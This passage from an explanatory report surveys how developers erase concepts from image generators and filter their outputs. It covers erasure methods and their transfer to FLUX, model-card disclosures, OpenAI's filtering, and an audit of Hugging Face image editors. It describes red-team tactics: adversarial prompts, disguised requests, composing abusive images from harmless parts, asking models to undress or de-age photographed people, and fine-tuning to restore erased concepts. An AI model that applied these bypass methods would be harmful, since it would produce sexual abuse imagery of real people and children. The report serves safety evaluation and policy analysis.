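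Removing a concept can make the model worse at generating unrelated ones. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in about half of the images after gradient ascent, compared with three quarters after UCE. The study left out abstract concepts such as violence, so it is unclear how well the two accounts apply to them.

Determined users have recovered erased concepts from models that seemed safe in ordinary tests. A concept can also reappear by chance. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that a prompt that looks safe in one test may produce the erased concept when the model starts from different random noise.

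Whether a concept remains in the model seems to be a separate question from whether it returns by accident. UCE left the most traces in Lu and colleagues' test, yet it was the best at keeping concepts erased when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless pictures. A developer worried that customers' fine-tuning will accidentally bring back erased celebrities might reasonably choose UCE, but it would be a poor choice against someone trying to recover the concept.

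### Starting again on a new base model

Most erasures change particular weights, so they cannot be transferred to a model with different layers. SPM's adapters worked on several models, but all were close relatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

UCE, MACE and ESD-x change cross-attention layers, but FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers. Their transformers process words and image patches together, so a developer has to work out again which weights to change. Both models also use the T5 text encoder alongside CLIP.

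Older methods vary widely in how well they work when adapted to FLUX.1 dev. On the I2P prompts, Zhang and colleagues report 605 exposed body parts for the original model, 506 after ESD, 344 or 390 after two versions of Concept Ablation, and 256 after MACE. ESD's 16% reduction is much smaller than the 83% that Gandikota and colleagues reported on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although they counted images instead of body parts. EraseAnything, which trains adapters designed for FLUX, left 199 exposed body parts and barely changed FID.

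Some erasure methods can still be applied to a new model, but each requires a new round of training. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) shows sample pictures from a successful erasure on Stable Diffusion 3, and reward-based methods such as FlowErase-RL train on FLUX directly.

### Moving an edited text encoder to FLUX

An edit to the text encoder can avoid another round of retraining if the old and new models share that encoder. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) edit the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a method called HiRM, then put it into FLUX.1 dev without further training.

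Earlier research had traced visual attributes to the encoder's first block of layers, while the full meaning of a prompt emerges only in the last. HiRM therefore trains only the first block but measures the result at the last. For a prompt with $T$ tokens that mentions the target, it minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - s\,r_t\rVert^2$$

where $h_t$ is the last block's output for token $t$, $r_t$ is a new direction and $s$ sets its strength. In one version, HiRM-R, the direction is random. In the other, HiRM-S, it comes from a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. For nudity, which has no obvious broader concept, HiRM-S subtracts the difference between prompts with and without nudity. Training needs only 1.6 GB of memory, about a tenth of what ESD needs.

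The next table shows results for nudity on FLUX.1 dev. Its middle columns give the percentage of images with nudity for one set of Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts and for I2P.

| Method | Changes FLUX's own weights? | Ring-A-Bell | I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 88.4 | 4.5 | 0.308 |
| Concept Ablation | Yes | 11.6 | 1.8 | 0.302 |
| EraseAnything | Yes | 29.5 | 2.6 | 0.305 |
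| HiRM-R | No | 37.9 | 3.2 | 0.308 |
| ESD | Yes | 41.1 | 2.9 | 0.307 |
| UCE | Yes | 65.3 | 3.3 | 0.309 |
| ESD with HiRM-R | Yes | 12.6 | 2.5 | 0.306 |
| EraseAnything with HiRM-R | Yes | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.305 |

HiRM-R more than halved nudity on the adversarial prompts without lowering the CLIP score, but Concept Ablation and EraseAnything did better. The same encoder had cut the Ring-A-Bell rate to zero on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The result on FLUX is probably weaker because HiRM leaves T5 unchanged, and T5 still passes the original prompt to the model. HiRM looks most useful alongside another method. A developer could install the edited encoder on the day a new model comes out and train a stronger erasure later.

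Lee and colleagues also put the edited encoder into a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to make more attractive pictures, and the encoder still suppressed the target concept. An operator could therefore fine-tune the image network first and add the edited encoder afterwards, much as Modular LoRA does with its safety adapter.

HiRM redirects every token in a prompt, which can also suppress harmless information. Combining an encoder edited for nudity with a U-Net from which SPEED had erased 50 celebrities lowered recognition of the celebrities meant to be kept from 88.5% to 79.3%. The edit also works only in models that use the same CLIP encoder, which excludes even Stable Diffusion 2.1.

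## What do developers of released image generators do?

Developers filter their training data and check prompts and images. At least two, Black Forest Labs and Krea, also fine-tune the weights before release, mainly against sexual imagery. Neither reports fine-tuning a released model again to cover a newly identified harm. OpenAI, which runs its image models on its own servers, instead describes filters around the model, which it can update at any time.

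### Filtering DALL·E 2's training data

In 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2, a diffusion model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, staff wrote a specification for each category, gathered a few hundred images that fitted it and a few hundred that did not, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled images the classifier had flagged, to reduce false alarms. They also labelled images similar to those it had missed, to find more of the unwanted content.

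OpenAI set the classifiers to catch nearly every image that broke its rules. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images were false positives. The company preferred to remove too much because it could teach the model more later, whereas it is "much harder to make the model forget" something.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit and violent content, but also fewer images of women. Its images for the prompt "a ceo" showed almost only men. The filters reduced how often "woman" appeared in captions by 14%, but reduced "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

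The correction was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and multiplied the image's training loss by

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, as if the image appeared four times. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would recognise broad groups of pictures instead of relearning the filter's exact rule. After weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values.

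Reweighting restores the proportions but can't bring back the variety of the deleted pictures. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI loosened some filters for that model, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

### What recent model cards disclose

For FLUX.2, the table draws on Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* model card and the company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). It also draws on Krea's June 2026 model card for Krea 2 and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

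| Model | Safety tuning of the weights | Harms | Published test results | Changes after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | Several rounds | Non-consensual intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material | About 3,800 prompts, outside testers | No retuning reported |
| Krea 2 | Yes, method not disclosed | Tests covered explicit content, intimate imagery, child safety and unnamed others | No figures | No retuning reported, but Krea reserves the right |
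| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | None described | Filters cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and others | Automated test of the whole system | Continuing improvements to filters |

Black Forest Labs describes its safety work in the most detail. It filtered the training data for FLUX.2, then fine-tuned the model to suppress certain concepts in response to text prompts and in edits to uploaded pictures. An outside firm, Cinder, attacked early, intermediate and final versions. In text prompts, its testers asked for abusive images directly, disguised the request, or tried to build an abusive image from harmless parts. They also uploaded pictures and asked the model to undress the people in them or make them look younger. Human labellers judged the results.

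Black Forest Labs reports that post-training reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and that its five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models. These results are encouraging, but the company commissioned the tests and published only relative rates. A tenfold difference could mean 5% instead of 50%, or 0.5% instead of 5%. The company doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, so outsiders can't tell whether it resembles ESD, Concept Ablation or something else. It cites the models' high general rankings as evidence that quality survived, but such rankings, like FID, could hide damage to a few related concepts.

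The test also did not cover attempts to undo the tuning with further training or LoRA adapters. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make this harder, but gives no measurements. In published research, even fine-tuning on harmless pictures has restored models' ability to generate erased content.

FLUX.2's safety tuning covers a much narrower range of concepts than erasure papers do. Black Forest Labs offers customers of its hosted service an adjustable filter for gore, and it supplies filters for copyrighted material with the downloadable model. Artists' styles and cartoon characters, which researchers often erase, do not appear among the concepts it tuned the weights against. Black Forest Labs' (2026) training-data summary for the newer FLUX 3, prepared on an EU template, lists "safety-filtered" images among the model's sources.

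Krea discloses less. It says it used "targeted fine-tuning techniques" against both direct and adversarial prompts and the released versions showed "high resilience", but it publishes no failure rates and doesn't name its outside evaluators. It released two versions: Turbo, which has had additional post-training, and Raw, which has not and is meant for people who want to fine-tune the model themselves. Krea doesn't say in the model card whether Raw includes the safety tuning.

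Krea's accounts of its data also differ. The model card describes a filter for some categories of harmful content. But *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) lists the only five grounds for removing images from the pretraining data, such as duplication or being AI-generated, and none concerns harm. A safety filter may have run at another stage.

Both companies also rely on deployers to add safeguards. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence requires filters or manual review, and the company may check known deployers at random. Krea's licence (2026) requires "reasonable and appropriate" content filters. Its examples of such filters include the Stable Diffusion v1 safety checker, which is easy to disable.

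### Filters on hosted services

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI filtered the training data and added checks before and after image generation. A language model refuses rule-breaking requests before they reach the generator. Another model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines the prompt and any uploaded picture, and later the finished image. The system card doesn't describe any safety tuning of the generator itself.

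OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce prohibited images. The table shows the results, as percentages, for Sunburst, one of the two models in the release.

| Prompts | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |

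The system relied almost entirely on filters to prevent unsafe sexual images, while for violence it usually returned a safe picture. The "blocked" column combines requests refused before generation with pictures caught afterwards, so we can't tell from the figures what the generator would have drawn without filters. The previous release produced unsafe images 1.64% of the time overall, and the newer release's improvement on that rate was not statistically significant.

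Methods for erasing concepts from diffusion models may not apply to OpenAI's current generators. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes its March 2025 image generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece rather than by removing noise. The Images 2.5 card does not specify an architecture.

An operator can extend some filters to a new harm without any training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model judges content against a written policy that it reads along with the content. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that teams can therefore change the policy quickly, and that OpenAI first built the approach for its own use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for emerging harms and for risks with too few examples to train a classifier. OpenAI does not say whether its image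 monitor works this way, and some of the monitor's improvements came from new training. OpenAI (2026) published a model card in November for an image classifier dedicated to child sexual abuse material.

Checking every image takes a lot of computing time for a service of this size. People create four billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A safeguard that added half a second to each, as Safe Latent Diffusion does in Upman and colleagues' timings, would use about 556,000 GPU-hours a week, more than three times the figure usually cited for training Stable Diffusion. OpenAI has not said publicly how long its own checks take, but it evidently accepts some extra computing time per image.

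Google's public descriptions are more general. For Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google DeepMind mentions data filtering and red teaming, including tests for child safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card adds that evaluations and red teaming helped "improve the model", which could mean changes to the weights, the filters or both.

### Where new entries on the list come from

A new law can require developers to address a harm by a set date. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to a ban on AI systems designed to create non-consensual intimate imagery. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) explain in *Unmoderated by Design* that the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such images. It was due to take effect on 2 December, subject to formal adoption by the Council of the EU.

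Red teams find weaknesses that the developer missed. Black Forest Labs wrote in February 2026 that it used Cinder's tests of unfinished FLUX.2 models to refine its safety measures. The company confirms in the FLUX.2 [dev] card that outside findings led to further fine-tuning before release. At that stage, the developer still has every earlier version of the weights and can return to one if an edit does too much damage. Developers may therefore rarely perform the long sequences of erasures on an already edited model that researchers test.

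Incidents can expose misuse that a test set leaves out, as the wave of sexualised pictures from Grok's image editor did in late December 2025. Most erasure research tests only text prompts, so it would not show whether a model undresses a person in an uploaded photograph.

Takedown requests usually concern a particular file or adapter. In July 2025, journalists reported that Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, hosted tools for making deepfake pornography of celebrities. The company asked for specifics, and according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the journalists sent it the models' web addresses. Deleting an adapter leaves the base model unchanged. Neither the FLUX.2 card nor the Krea 2 card mentions erasing a concept in response to such a request.

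A developer also has to turn a legal or social category into something a model can learn. Consent is not visible in a picture, so "non-consensual" cannot be a target concept the way "Van Gogh" can. Black Forest Labs' labellers instead checked whether a person was both undressed and identifiable. Tuning on this rule will presumably suppress some images that the person agreed to.

### Seven of nine image editors

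In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published a test of image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where visitors can run models in a browser through small apps called Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that the site ranked as most relevant on 25 June. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for the same pose and face, "but topless". Seven of the nine models complied with this undisguised request.

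They also collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. The code review could miss a filter that runs on another company's server, and the language model may have made mistakes. Still, the two results together are good evidence that many popular tools lack basic safeguards. Licences that require filters may not help much if nobody enforces them, though the report doesn't name the nine models or their licences.

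The test cannot show how well safety fine-tuning works, because it doesn't establish which of the nine models had received any. A model that complied may never have had safety tuning, may have lost it through later fine-tuning, or may have complied despite it. The two that did not comply may have been trained on filtered data or may be poor at this kind of edit. Measuring the effect of safety fine-tuning requires testing the same model before and after it, as Black Forest Labs did in its evaluation, and using more than one prompt.

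Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. They collected 1,081 different submissions in a week. An AI classifier judged 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. They consider the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual content. But every request failed, so some people may have tried several wordings, each of which would count separately.

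Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable individuals, and the face comes from the uploaded photograph, so erasing a list of celebrities' names would do little against this kind of abuse. A developer would have to stop the model from undressing anyone.

After the findings came out, France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French portal for reporting illegal online content, as Loupia reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026). A letter to Hugging Face dated 30 July, on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cited the test and expressed "serious concerns" about the company's protection of women and children. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce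 such images. Hugging Face could use a tool like this to find unsafe apps without knowing how their models were trained.
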